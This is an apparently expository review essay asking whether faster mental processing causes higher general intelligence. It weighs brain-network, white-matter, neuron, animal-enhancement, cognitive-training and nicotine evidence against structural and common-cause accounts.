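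The test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers might have taken longer only because they reached harder puzzles. The researchers therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers gave correct answers faster than lower scorers on the first eight puzzles but took longer on the remaining sixteen.

The same people did better on two simple tests of speed, and their scores on these tests correlated at 0.23 and 0.16 with the number of puzzles they solved. The puzzles had no time limit, so time limits cannot fully explain why speed and reasoning are correlated, but the remaining link is weak.

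High scorers' long solving times do not show that they think slowly, because total time depends on the number of steps as well as the length of each one. For example, someone who works through 100 steps of 320 milliseconds each needs 32 seconds, but is more likely to be right than someone who settles for an answer after 50 steps of 400 milliseconds each, which takes 20 seconds.

Guessing probably contributes too. Schirner and colleagues timed only correct answers, but low scorers who got a very hard puzzle right may well have guessed. Engelhardt and Goldhammer note that people who give up on a task early are both fast and inaccurate. High scorers may take longer partly because solving a puzzle takes more time than guessing.

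Schirner and colleagues favour an explanation based on how brain regions work together. They built computer models of the brains of 650 participants, fitted each to that person's brain scans, and connected it to a simulated circuit in which two groups of neurons compete to decide between two answers. When activity in the relevant regions was more synchronised and their input weaker, the circuit usually took longer to decide and made fewer mistakes. With less synchrony, it decided too early. Stronger input made its memories easier to overwrite, which can be an advantage in quick, simple tasks.

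Data from real people provide little support for this mechanism. Participants with more synchronised brain activity took slightly longer to solve puzzles (a correlation of 0.13), but they did not score higher on g (0.02). The strongest results appeared only when the researchers grouped participants and averaged their data, which removes most of the variation between individuals. The researchers acknowledge that their mechanism may be one of infinitely many that could explain the data.

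The behavioural finding does not depend on the brain models, and it narrows the speed theory. A supporter can still argue that quick steps let people get further into a problem before they lose track, so it is worth their while to continue when a slower person would give up. This simultaneity mechanism requires a partial speed-up. A uniform speed-up would only have shortened the time spent on every puzzle, including the hard ones, and the higher scorers in this study did not show that pattern.

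## The argument that brain structure and memory capacity cause higher intelligence

High scorers spend longer on hard puzzles, perhaps because they can keep going where other people lose track. Supporters of structural accounts think this ability depends on how much a mind can hold, which processes it has and how its parts connect. They accept that faster people tend to score higher, but see speed as a by-product of a well-built brain or as one influence among several. They disagree about which part of the structure matters, and therefore about what an enhancement would have to change.

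### Room for more items

Working memory capacity correlates strongly with fluid reasoning, perhaps because hard problems have more parts than some people can hold in mind. On a related view, the limit is on how many links between items people can hold in mind, rather than how many items. For example, someone solving a matrix puzzle has to remember that the circle belongs to the top row and grows from left to right, and remembering "circle" and "grows" separately doesn't help. A person who can hold four items in mind can compare six pairs of them, while someone who can hold six items can compare 15 pairs, so a modest gain in capacity might help a lot with problems that involve relations between items.

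On either view, an enhancement has to let people hold more items in mind at once. Quicker rehearsal or slower fading of memories would do this even without new brain tissue. Capacity could therefore rise through a partial speed-up, in which case the working memory account and the speed theory predict the same result.

### Many processes and no general ability

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, argue that people have no general mental ability and that each test instead draws on several processes. Executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, help with almost any problem. Other processes help only with one kind of material, such as words or shapes. People who are good at executive processes therefore do somewhat better on most tests, so scores on different tests correlate.

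The idea goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 3,000 independent processes, and each test uses a random 1,000 of them and adds up how well they work. Any two tests then share about 333 processes, a third of what each one uses, so their scores correlate at about one third. With ten such tests, the g factor again captures 40 percent of the variance. Yet the chance that all ten tests use a particular process is 1 in 59,049, so they probably have no process in common.

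Kovacs and Conway replace Thomson's random processes with specific kinds and add a rule for how they combine. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives the equation, which in simplified form is:

chance of a correct answer = the product, over all the domains an item requires, of 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A domain is a group of related processes, such as spatial or executive ones. The quantity s is a weighted sum of how far a person's processes in a domain exceed what the item demands. A strong process can make up for a weak one in the same domain but not in another. Suppose someone passes the spatial part of a puzzle 90% of the time and the executive part 60% of the time. They solve the puzzle 54% of the time. Raising s by 1 in the spatial domain increases this to 58%, whereas the same gain in the executive domain increases it to 72%. Executive processes are this person's bottleneck,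 so improving other processes raises their success rate only a little.

The theory gives less practical guidance than the example suggests. Conway, Kovacs and their colleagues concede in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that the original theory treated the executive system as a black box. Researchers disagree about which executive processes exist and how to measure them, so someone who wanted to improve them would not know where to start.

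Kovacs and Conway also use brain damage to argue against a general ability, or g. An injury can harm a person's spatial abilities and spare their verbal ones, or the reverse, which should not happen if the person uses one ability for both. A believer in g can reply that the injury affects a specific ability and leaves the general one alone. Arthur Jensen, who supported the speed theory, instead proposed that g reflects a feature all mental processes share, such as their speed, rather than being a process itself. Damage to one part of the brain is no evidence against a shared feature, so the objection works better against a single reasoning module than against the speed theory.

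### Abilities that help one another grow

Another way to explain g without a single cause is mutualism, in which abilities help one another develop. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to learn to reason, for instance, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of new words. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) introduced the theory, using equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the growth of ability i as:

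dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of the ability, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The growth rate aᵢ has dropped out. In this model, a child whose abilities all grow twice as fast reaches the same adult level in half the time. To end up higher, the child needs higher limits or abilities that help one another more. But growth rate is not the same as processing speed, and a supporter of the speed theory could argue that faster processing raises the limits.

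Suppose ten abilities each have a limit of 10, the level they would reach by themselves, and each ability raises every other with a strength of 0.06. All ten then reach 21.7. Even if the limits vary independently between people, the abilities correlate at about 0.30, and the g factor captures 37% of the variance. Raising one limit from 10 to 15 brings that ability to 27.1, a gain of 25%, but raises the other nine by only about 3% each. An enhancement that targeted one ability would therefore improve the others slightly, and a large general gain would require raising many limits.

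The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that the g factor is stable from about age three. He argued that if abilities correlate because they have helped one another for years, the correlations should be lower in young children. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. The model also assumes that one ability helps another by the same amount in everyone, which van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

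Correlations between test scores cannot show which theory is right. Kovacs and Conway cite a proof that no statistical test can distinguish Thomson's model from one with a single general factor. Van der Maas and colleagues note that if all abilities help each other equally, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor that affects all tests equally. An experiment that improved one executive process could help distinguish process overlap theory from mutualism. Process overlap theory predicts an immediate rise on every test that uses the process, whereas mutualism predicts that other abilities would improve slowly, if at all in adults.

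On both theories, g is not a single thing that could be sped up or enlarged. Van der Maas and colleagues compare it to an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but does not cause their success. Kovacs and Conway (2019) likewise treat IQ as an index of specific abilities. A drug could still raise the index by improving several of its components, but searching for a part of the brain that produces g would fail. *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence* makes this case against a proposal that g comes from how well cells produce energy.

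Van der Maas and colleagues think the theories may each be partly right. In their combined model, tests share processes, abilities help one another grow, and some abilities matter more because they connect to more of the others. Working memory is their main example. If it is that central, it could correlate almost perfectly with g without being the same thing, and improving it would help more than improving vocabulary.

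### Networks across the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for the relevant structure in brain scans. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed that intelligence depends on a set of regions mostly in the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, and the parietal lobes, further back. Stammen explains in *Robust associations between white matter* that each region is thought to handle certain stages of abstract reasoning, so the connections between them must carry information quickly and accurately. Other researchers look at connections across the whole brain. A local change might be enough to raise intelligence if a few connections limit reasoning, but not if the quality of the wiring matters everywhere.

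| Account | Why test scores correlate | What an enhancement would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Hard tests all need room for several items or links | How much a person can hold at once |
| Process overlap | Different tests use some of the same executive processes | Several executive processes |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | The limits of many abilities, or how much they help one another |
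| Frontal and parietal network | Many tests depend on the same regions and connections | Those regions and the connections between them |
| Whole-brain network | All thinking depends on the quality of the wiring | Connections throughout the brain |

The accounts disagree more about g than about the brain. For example, process overlap theory is compatible with a frontal and parietal network, because many tests could use the same regions for different executive processes.

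### White matter

White matter consists mainly of nerve fibres wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes signals travel faster, so it is an obvious place to look for a structural property that affects speed. In *Brain white matter tract integrity as a neural foundation for general intelligence*, Penke, Muñoz Maniega and colleagues (2012) scanned 420 people in their early seventies and took three measurements of 12 large bundles of fibres. One, fractional anisotropy, measures how strongly water in the tissue moves in one direction, as it does along intact fibres. People whose fibres looked healthy in one bundle tended to have healthy-looking fibres in the others, so the researchers calculated a brain-wide score for each measurement.

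Together, the three scores explained 10% of the variance in g, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32. This link disappeared once the researchers accounted for processing speed. They concluded that healthy white matter supports intelligence by allowing fast processing.

The link between white matter and intelligence may be weaker in younger adults, because white matter and test scores both decline in old age and people in their seventies differ in how much they have declined. In *The latent organization of white matter microstructure*, Jungeblut, Genç and colleagues (2026) studied 365 people aged 18 to 74. A rise of one standard deviation in brain-wide fractional anisotropy went with a rise of 0.26 standard deviations in scores on matrix puzzles. Controlling for age reduced this to 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points.

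It is also unclear whether myelin is responsible. Fractional anisotropy rises with both the amount of myelin and the density of nerve fibres. Jungeblut and colleagues used a more specific marker of myelin in 150 of their participants, and its link with matrix scores was no longer significant after they controlled for age. PsyPost's *Scientists identify a crucial brain feature connecting genetics to intelligence* describes a study of 64 fibre bundles in which the density of fibres was related to general intelligence but the amount of myelin was not. These results favour structure over speed, because more fibres give a brain more wiring, whereas more myelin mainly makes the existing wiring faster. However, Penke and colleagues used the same myelin marker as Jungeblut and colleagues, and it did predict g in their larger sample of older adults.

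### Larger neurons with faster signals

Surgeons who operate deep in the brain sometimes have to remove healthy tissue to reach a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures. This tissue gave researchers a rare chance to examine living neurons from people who had taken an IQ test. In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018) studied 46 such patients, whose IQs ranged from 62 to 125. The tissue came from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain.

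The researchers reconstructed 72 neurons from 25 patients and measured the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Patients with longer dendrites tended to have higher IQs, with a correlation of 0.51. Because there were so few patients, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.14 to 0.75.

Researchers recorded electrical pulses from 129 neurons in 31 patients and measured how steeply the voltage rose at the start of each pulse, which is different from how often a neuron fires. When neurons fired 20 to 40 times a second, steeper rises were associated with higher IQs (a correlation of 0.46). Pulses became less steep as neurons fired repeatedly, falling to 84% of their initial steepness in patients with IQs above 100 and to 74% in those with IQs below 100.

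Computer models of the 72 neurons connect the two findings. In the models, larger dendrites made pulses start more abruptly, which let a neuron time its pulses more precisely. The largest model neurons could follow inputs that changed 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones could follow only about 200 changes a second. The neurons' structure therefore affected their speed. Larger dendrites also have room for more connections, so they might help a neuron combine more information even if its pulses were no faster.

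These patients were not typical of the population, and most took drugs for epilepsy. Goriounova and colleagues found no correlation between the properties of the neurons and how long patients had been ill or how often they had seizures. Nobody can take similar samples from healthy volunteers, so it will be hard to confirm whether the results apply to them.

### Why these findings fit either account

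Some brain properties go with higher intelligence, and some of these probably make processing faster. The findings do not show whether faster processing contributes to the higher intelligence. Healthy white matter might make people faster, and that speed might make them more intelligent. On the common-cause account, white matter affects speed and intelligence separately, for example by carrying signals faster and with fewer errors.

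In Penke and colleagues' analysis, white matter no longer predicted intelligence once they took speed into account. This seems to favour the speed theory, but the same result could appear if speed tests measure the state of the brain better than scans do. Someone's reaction time reflects damage throughout the brain, including some that a scanner misses. The scan would then add nothing to the prediction once reaction time was known, even if speed itself did not raise intelligence.

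Even if speed and intelligence are correlated because they share a cause, white matter is probably not the whole cause. If a single property causes two things separately, the correlation between them is the product of its correlations with each. Speed and intelligence correlate at about 0.24 on average, and white matter and intelligence at about 0.32, so white matter would have to correlate with speed at about 0.75 to explain the whole link. This calculation is rough, because the figures come from different groups of people and scans measure white matter imperfectly, but it suggests that a common cause would have to include other properties of the brain, perhaps the size of neurons.

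### Mice whose receptors stay open longer

In animal experiments, researchers can change the brain directly. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, a component of the NMDA receptor. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* explains that this receptor detects coincidences. It opens only when a chemical signal arrives from one neuron while the receiving neuron is already active, and this triggers changes that strengthen the connection between them. NR2B keeps the receptor open longer, so events further apart in time can still become linked.

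Mice with extra NR2B were better at recognising familiar objects, remembering where they had received a shock and finding a hidden platform in a pool of water. *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* reports that extra NR2B also improved the memory of older mice. *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2011) reports better working memory, and *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the memory result also held in rats. Tsien was a co-author of both papers, so neither is an independent replication.

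This is a problem for the idea that a better brain is a faster one, because the change slowed one step. The change resembles the earlier example of a person who completed more steps because their memories faded more slowly, but NR2B affects how memories form, not how long a thought stays in mind.

Strengthening connections in the brain improved memory only in mice whose brains could still weaken connections normally, according to *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor*. Mice with a modified form of NR2B had stronger connections after stimulation, but their brains were less able to weaken connections and their memory was worse. Extra copies of NR2A, a related component, also harmed long-term memory. Weakening may help memory by removing irrelevant connections that would otherwise add noise.

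### Mice with human glial cells

Glial cells support neurons and influence the connections between them. In 2013 Xiaoning Han, Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues injected human cells that develop into glia into the brains of newborn mice. Many became astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells that are much larger and more complex in people than in mice. As adults, the mice learned faster in several tests, including mazes and associating a sound with a shock. Mice that received mouse cells instead did not improve, so surgery and extra cells alone cannot explain the gain.

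*Future think* says that human astrocytes operate three times as fast as those of mice, a figure that refers to the calcium waves the cells use as signals. *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* adds that the grafted human cells touched more connections between neurons than mouse astrocytes did. The graft therefore changed both speed and structure, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

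A later experiment gave a less clear result. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* reports that the human cells survived for at least 18 months but mostly became precursors of a different type of glial cell. The improvement in learning was associated with an Alzheimer's-linked mutation that some of the cells carried. Because the cells developed differently, this was not a failed replication, but the paper cautions that results from such grafts should be interpreted carefully.

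### Guppies bred for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size relative to body length. They started with three groups of 75 breeding pairs and bred a large-brained and a small-brained line from each. After two generations, the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. Large-brained females did better on a test of learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males were faster to learn the route through a maze to a female. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

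The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the results showed an effect of brain size on learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. One difficulty is that breeding can change other traits along with the brain. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that large-brained guppies also had a more proactive personality, and a bolder fish might learn a maze sooner because it explores more. The experiment also compared large-brained lines with small-brained lines but not with ordinary guppies, so part of the difference could come from harm to the small-brained fish.

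By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in the number of neurons. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a test of 96 seventh-generation females in which the choice that earned food kept switching. Brain size did not predict how the fish learned, despite the larger difference in brain size between the lines. The benefit of a larger brain may therefore be limited to some kinds of learning.

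### From learning in animals to intelligence in people

The experiments show that changing a brain's structure can improve learning, but learning one task faster is not the same as having higher general intelligence. The mice mostly took memory tests. In people, a drug that improved memory for places and shocks might leave scores on matrix reasoning tests unchanged. To link these results to g, researchers would need to give the animals many different tasks, show that scores on them correlate, and then show that the treatment improves performance across all of them.

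Some of the changes may also have no equivalent in people. Human glial cells cannot give people the advantage they gave mice, because people already have them. No one knows whether extra NR2B would help humans, whose brains might already be close to the best balance between strengthening and weakening connections. The guppy experiment is closer to a change that could occur in people, because it used differences that already existed within a species, but fish brains are much simpler than ours.

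### Human and chimpanzee brains

Evolution has changed brains more than any of these experiments did. A human brain weighs about 1.3 kilograms and a chimpanzee's about 0.4, so ours is roughly three times as large. If two brains have the same shape, the one with three times the volume is about 44% longer, so a signal travelling at the same speed takes 44% more time to cross it. Unless human fibres are faster, we are more intelligent than chimpanzees despite longer delays.

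Less is known about the speed of individual neurons, because recordings from living chimpanzee brain tissue are scarce. Human neurons differ from those of other animals in both speed and structure. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* reports that human connections between neurons recover three to four times faster after use than those of rodents and can pass on information at up to nine times the rate of those in mice. Human neurons in the same layers of the cortex also have dendrites three times as large as those of rodents and macaques. Humans are much more closely related to chimpanzees than to these animals, so the figures may be of little use in explaining how humans and chimpanzees differ.

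The difference in brain size makes it unlikely that speed alone explains human intelligence, but size may not explain everything either. People also grow up with language and knowledge that earlier generations accumulated, and a chimpanzee with a larger brain would still lack both.

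## What counts as raising general intelligence

Few people would say a drug had raised general intelligence if it only improved scores on a few memory tests. It is harder to say what would count, because researchers see only test scores, which can rise for many reasons.

### Why scores rise without a change in ability

Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, gives the example of a student who takes the SAT, a US college admission test, while ill and again when well. The second score is probably higher, but only because the first was a poor estimate of the student's ability.

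People also tend to do better the second time they take a test because they know what to expect. *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?* (Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg, 2015) used eye movements to study how people approached a matrix test, and attributed a substantial part of the variation in score gains to better strategies.

Scores can also change by chance. Suppose nobody's ability changes between two sittings of an IQ test, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9. About 30% of people would still see their scores rise or fall by 7 points or more. People recruited because they had scored 80 would average about 82 on the second test without any treatment.

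A control group that takes the same tests deals with most of these problems, since its scores should rise for the same reasons. This works best if the control group also does an activity that seems useful, because people who expect to improve may try harder.

### One test, one ability or all of them

A treatment might improve a person's skill at one test, an ability that several similar tests measure, or g. A control group cannot distinguish these, but comparing gains on tests with different g loadings can help. A test's g loading is its correlation with g. If a treatment raised g by 0.3 standard deviations and changed nothing else, scores would rise by 0.24 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.15 on a test with a loading of 0.5.

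| What improved | Practised test | Other tests of the same ability | Tests of other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at one test | Rises | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| One ability, such as working memory | Rises | Rise | Little or no change |
| g | Rises | Rise | Rise, with larger gains on tests with higher loadings |

*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies of working memory training. People improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the tasks they had practised or very similar ones, and by about 0.3 on other working memory tasks. The average gain was below 0.1 on tests of verbal and non-verbal ability, reading and arithmetic. The training may have improved working memory a little, but these results give no sign that it raised g.

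Researchers who use only one test cannot tell the rows of the table apart. Bergman Nutley, Söderqvist and colleagues therefore estimated fluid reasoning from what four sets of puzzles had in common (*Gains in fluid intelligence after training non-verbal reasoning in 4-year-old children*). The tests also need to look different from the training, because people can improve their test-specific skills just by becoming familiar with a test (Colom et al., 2013).

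### Haier's argument and the replies

Haier concluded in 2014 that nobody had yet shown that training, early childhood education or any other treatment raises intelligence. His main argument is that IQ scores only compare people with one another, so a rise from 100 to 103 may not be the same amount of improvement as one from 133 to 136. IQ has no true zero, and he thinks a convincing demonstration needs a scale that has one, such as grams or milliseconds.

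This requirement is too strict. The Celsius scale has no true zero either, but a thermometer can still show that a room has become warmer. If researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment and the treated group then did better on a wide range of tests, they would have good evidence that the treatment improved something general. They would need a true zero only to say that people had become, for example, 10% more intelligent. Haier himself accepts that large randomised studies which test people only afterwards avoid some of the difficulties.

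He also asks what training would achieve if everyone received it and their rank order stayed the same. It could still achieve a lot, just as everyone in a class can grow taller without changing their order by height.

One replacement Haier considers is Arthur Jensen's proposal to measure intelligence by reaction times in standard tasks. Reaction times have a true zero, but this measure would build the speed theory into the definition of intelligence. A drug that only helped people press a key sooner would count as raising their intelligence.

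Haier's practical objections are stronger. Many studies used a single test, and several attempts to repeat the best-known results failed. Most studies also did not report how many trained people improved, or whether some controls improved just as much.

*We Can Boost IQ* (Stankov and Lee, 2020) defends the opposite view with an experiment from Yugoslavia in the 1970s. The psychologist Radivoj Kvashchev had 149 students at one high school do creative problem-solving exercises at least once a week for three years. In one exercise, they had to work out how a captive tied to a tree could eat a piece of bread hanging five centimetres from his mouth. He could blow on it to make it swing. Another 147 students, at a different school, had ordinary lessons. Both groups took 28 intelligence tests at age 15 and again at 19, a year after the training ended.

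The trained students gained an average of 7.00 points per test and the others 4.71. The difference equals 7 IQ points when measured against the spread of scores at age 15, 14 against the spread at 19, and 10 against the average of the two, which Stankov and Lee prefer. The spread had narrowed by age 19, perhaps partly because the best students were close to the maximum score. This makes the larger figures doubtful, although that maximum would also have held down the best students' gains. The trained group had started slightly behind, so its lead at 19 was only 1.48 points, or about 5 IQ points against the spread at 15.

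The gain was broad, since the trained students improved more on every test except arithmetic, where the groups were about equal. But only one school received the training, so its teachers or some other difference between the schools could explain the result. The experiment makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that long training can raise general intelligence.

Researchers have also disagreed about shorter training. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* combined 20 studies of n-back training, in which people compare each item in a sequence with one they saw or heard a few steps earlier. It found a small gain in fluid reasoning. Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues (2015), in *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes*, give this gain as 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme objected that it came mainly from studies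 without active control groups. *There is no convincing evidence that working memory training is NOT effective* defends the original conclusion. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, concluded from later meta-analyses that cognitive training has zero overall effect on abilities very different from those trained.

The most direct claim of a rise in g concerns children with a low birth weight. UC Santa Barbara's *Nature Versus Nurture* reports psychologist John Protzko's conclusion that an early intervention raised these children's general intelligence as well as their test scores. If he is right, Haier's conclusion no longer holds. However, the gain faded after the intervention ended, as it did in other early programmes. *Changing priorities in the development of cognitive competence and school learning* reports gains of up to 7 or 8 IQ points at the end of such programmes, but only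 1 or 2 points three years later.

A gain over a control group can fade because the treated children lose what they gained or because the other children catch up. To separate these explanations, Protzko's *Latent Cognitive Effects from Cognitive Training in the Elderly* analysed a randomised trial of 2,382 people, aged about 74 on average, whose abilities were no longer growing. Memory training improved memory slightly, and reasoning training improved reasoning even less. Neither raised g. Both gains had disappeared a year later, and since the control group's abilities were not growing, the trained people in this trial lost what they had gained.

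### Do the best measures of g improve most?

If g rises, scores should rise most on the tests with the highest g loadings. *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), by Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues, checked this in 64 studies in which people took tests twice. They correlated the tests' g loadings with the average gains on them, a technique called the method of correlated vectors. Estrada and colleagues report that the correlation was −1, so scores rose least on the best measures of g. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues concluded that the gains had nothing to do with g.

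The method has a serious weakness, because a correlation doesn't measure how large the differences in gains are. Suppose four tests with loadings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 show gains of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 standard deviations. The correlation between loadings and gains is −1, although people improved almost equally on all four tests. The result can also depend heavily on which tests the researchers include, as data from Estrada and colleagues illustrate.

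In one study, 477 students took four reasoning tests twice, four weeks apart. Between the two sessions, one group practised memory tasks, another practised speed and attention tasks, and a third did nothing. All three groups improved by about the same amount, so the practice between sessions made no measurable difference. The table shows the average gains. Its last column shows the gains expected if only g had risen, by enough to explain the gain on the spatial test.

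| Test | Loading relative to the spatial test | Gain in correct answers | Expected gain if only g rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 1.00 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.93 | 0.21 | 2.72 |
| Matrices | 0.61 | 1.41 | 1.78 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.58 | 1.58 | 1.70 |

Loadings and gains in this table correlate at about 0.2. Without the spatial test, the correlation is almost −1.

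Estrada and colleagues used a better method. They tested a statistical model in which average scores could change only through g. It fitted the data poorly, so they concluded that a rise in g did not explain the gains. However, most of the mismatch in the table comes from the abstract reasoning test. The students answered the odd-numbered questions in the first session and the even-numbered ones in the second. If the even-numbered abstract questions were harder, the added difficulty could have hidden a real improvement. The study is therefore weaker evidence against a rise in g than its large sample suggests.

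James Flynn, who studied the rise in test scores across generations, objected to using g as the standard. Estrada and colleagues quote his example in which gains on every part of an intelligence test are three times as large as those observed. The pattern of gains would still fail the test for a rise in g, even though people would have become much better at many difficult tasks. Cato Unbound's *Measuring Two Different Things* (2007) adds that skills can improve separately over the years while people who are good at one remain good at the others. The tests would then correlate as before, so those correlations cannot show what changed.

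Protzko (2017), in *Effects of cognitive training on the structure of intelligence*, offers a different reason why training might not raise g. In the usual model, g influences narrower abilities such as working memory, but they do not influence g, so training working memory would leave g unchanged even if some other treatment could raise it. Mutualism, by contrast, predicts that a gain in one ability should gradually improve the others. The failure of one kind of training is therefore better evidence about how abilities affect one another than about whether intelligence can change.

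A treatment can be valuable without raising g, so it makes sense to report how far a gain spreads and not dismiss gains in narrower abilities. But someone who claims to have raised general intelligence should show gains on many different tests, including those that measure g best.

### A faster person on a timed test

Even a broad gain may come only from speed if all the tests have time limits. Suppose a test has 30 equally difficult questions and lasts 20 minutes. Someone who takes 50 seconds per question has time for 24, and scores 18 if they get 75% of those right. If they speed up to 40 seconds without losing accuracy, they finish all 30 and score 22.5 on average.

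| Change | Time per question | Correct answers | Timed score | Untimed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 s | 75% | 18 | 22.5 |
| Faster, equally accurate | 40 s | 75% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Faster, less careful | 40 s | 70% | 21 | 21 |
| Better reasoning, no faster | 50 s | 85% | 20.4 | 25.5 |

The person in the second row has become better at the timed test but no better at solving the problems when given enough time. The person in the third row hurries, which raises the timed score and lowers the untimed one. The person in the last row reasons better than the others but gains less on the timed test than either person who sped up.

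Real tests often put the hardest questions last, so reaching more of them usually adds fewer points than in this example. The problem still matters in practice. Bergman Nutley and colleagues note that a well-known study of n-back training by Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues measured fluid reasoning with a single matrix test limited to 10 minutes.

### Five questions to ask about an intervention

To find out whether an intervention raised intelligence, and whether it did so through speed, researchers need to answer five questions:

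1. Did speed change? A shorter reaction time is not enough, since the person may only have moved faster or become less careful. Drift rate or inspection time gives better evidence.
2. Did untimed reasoning change? Researchers should also record how long people spend on each problem, because a faster person may use the time saved to check their answers.
3. Did the gain spread across tests? This requires several different tests of each ability, which Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm (2022) say studies of working memory training often lack.
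4. Did the change in speed account for the change in reasoning? Both may have improved for separate reasons.
5. Did the gain last? A drug's effect may be real but end when the drug leaves the body. A gain that continues after treatment must come from something people learned or from a lasting change in the brain.

The fourth question is the hardest. Researchers usually approach it with mediation analysis. They multiply the treatment's effect on speed by the strength of the link between speed and reasoning within each group, and treat the product as the part of the reasoning gain that came through speed.

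This analysis can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a drug raises alertness by 0.5 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of alertness adds 0.8 standard deviations to speed and 0.5 to reasoning, and speed has no effect on reasoning. The drug then raises speed by 0.4 standard deviations and reasoning by 0.25. Within each group, alert people are both faster and better at reasoning, so people who are one standard deviation faster score 0.4 standard deviations higher on reasoning. The analysis multiplies the drug's effect on speed (0.4) by this difference in reasoning (0.4) and attributes 0.16 of the 0.25 gain, or 64%, to speed, when the true share is zero.

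Random assignment does not prevent this error. It makes the groups comparable before treatment, but fast and slow people within a group can still differ in other ways. Researchers could correct for alertness if they measured it well, but they cannot measure everything that might affect both speed and reasoning.

A more informative test is to change speed with a second treatment. If that treatment makes people faster by the same amount, on the same measures, but does not improve their reasoning, the first treatment probably did not work through speed. Timing can also help, because an improvement in reasoning that comes before any change in speed must have another cause.

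## Drugs and electrical stimulation that speed up thinking

Fast and slow people differ in many ways besides speed, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of speed. A drug can make the same person faster for a few hours. If their reasoning does not improve, this counts against the speed theory, as long as the speed-up was large enough to matter and the drug did not impair reasoning in some other way.

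### The nicotine experiment

Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) describe the simplest version of the speed theory, in which processing speed is g. To test whether speed causes intelligence, they ran a double-blind experiment in which volunteers received either nicotine through the skin or a placebo.

*Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract about the experiment by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, reports results for 47 people, each tested both with nicotine and with a placebo. In the Sternberg memory-scanning task, nicotine shortened reaction times (p = 0.026) and P3 latencies (p = 0.010). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nicotine had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Intelligence scores did not change significantly (p = 0.078). Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict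 theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence, and favour the common-cause account.

Based on the test statistics in the abstract, reaction times fell by 0.34 standard deviations and P3 latencies by 0.39, measured against how much the changes varied between people. Intelligence scores changed by 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers treated this as no effect, but it was more than three quarters as large as the change in reaction times.

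The conference abstract does not give the direction of this change, and the published abstract reports only that nicotine had no effect. If people's intelligence scores in the two sessions correlated at 0.8, the change would equal about 2.5 IQ points. The 95% confidence interval for nicotine's effect on IQ would then run from −0.3 to +5.3 points if scores rose, or from −5.3 to +0.3 if they fell.

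### How large a gain the speed theory predicts

An experiment with 47 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If that standard deviation is about 10 IQ points, the detectable change is about 4 points. The speed theory predicts a smaller change, because nicotine made people only slightly faster.

If speed measures also correlate at 0.8 between sessions, reaction times improved by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the variation between people, and P3 latencies by about 0.25. Multiplying these by the correlation between speed and intelligence gives the predicted gain in intelligence. This calculation is generous to the theory because it assumes speed causes the whole correlation.

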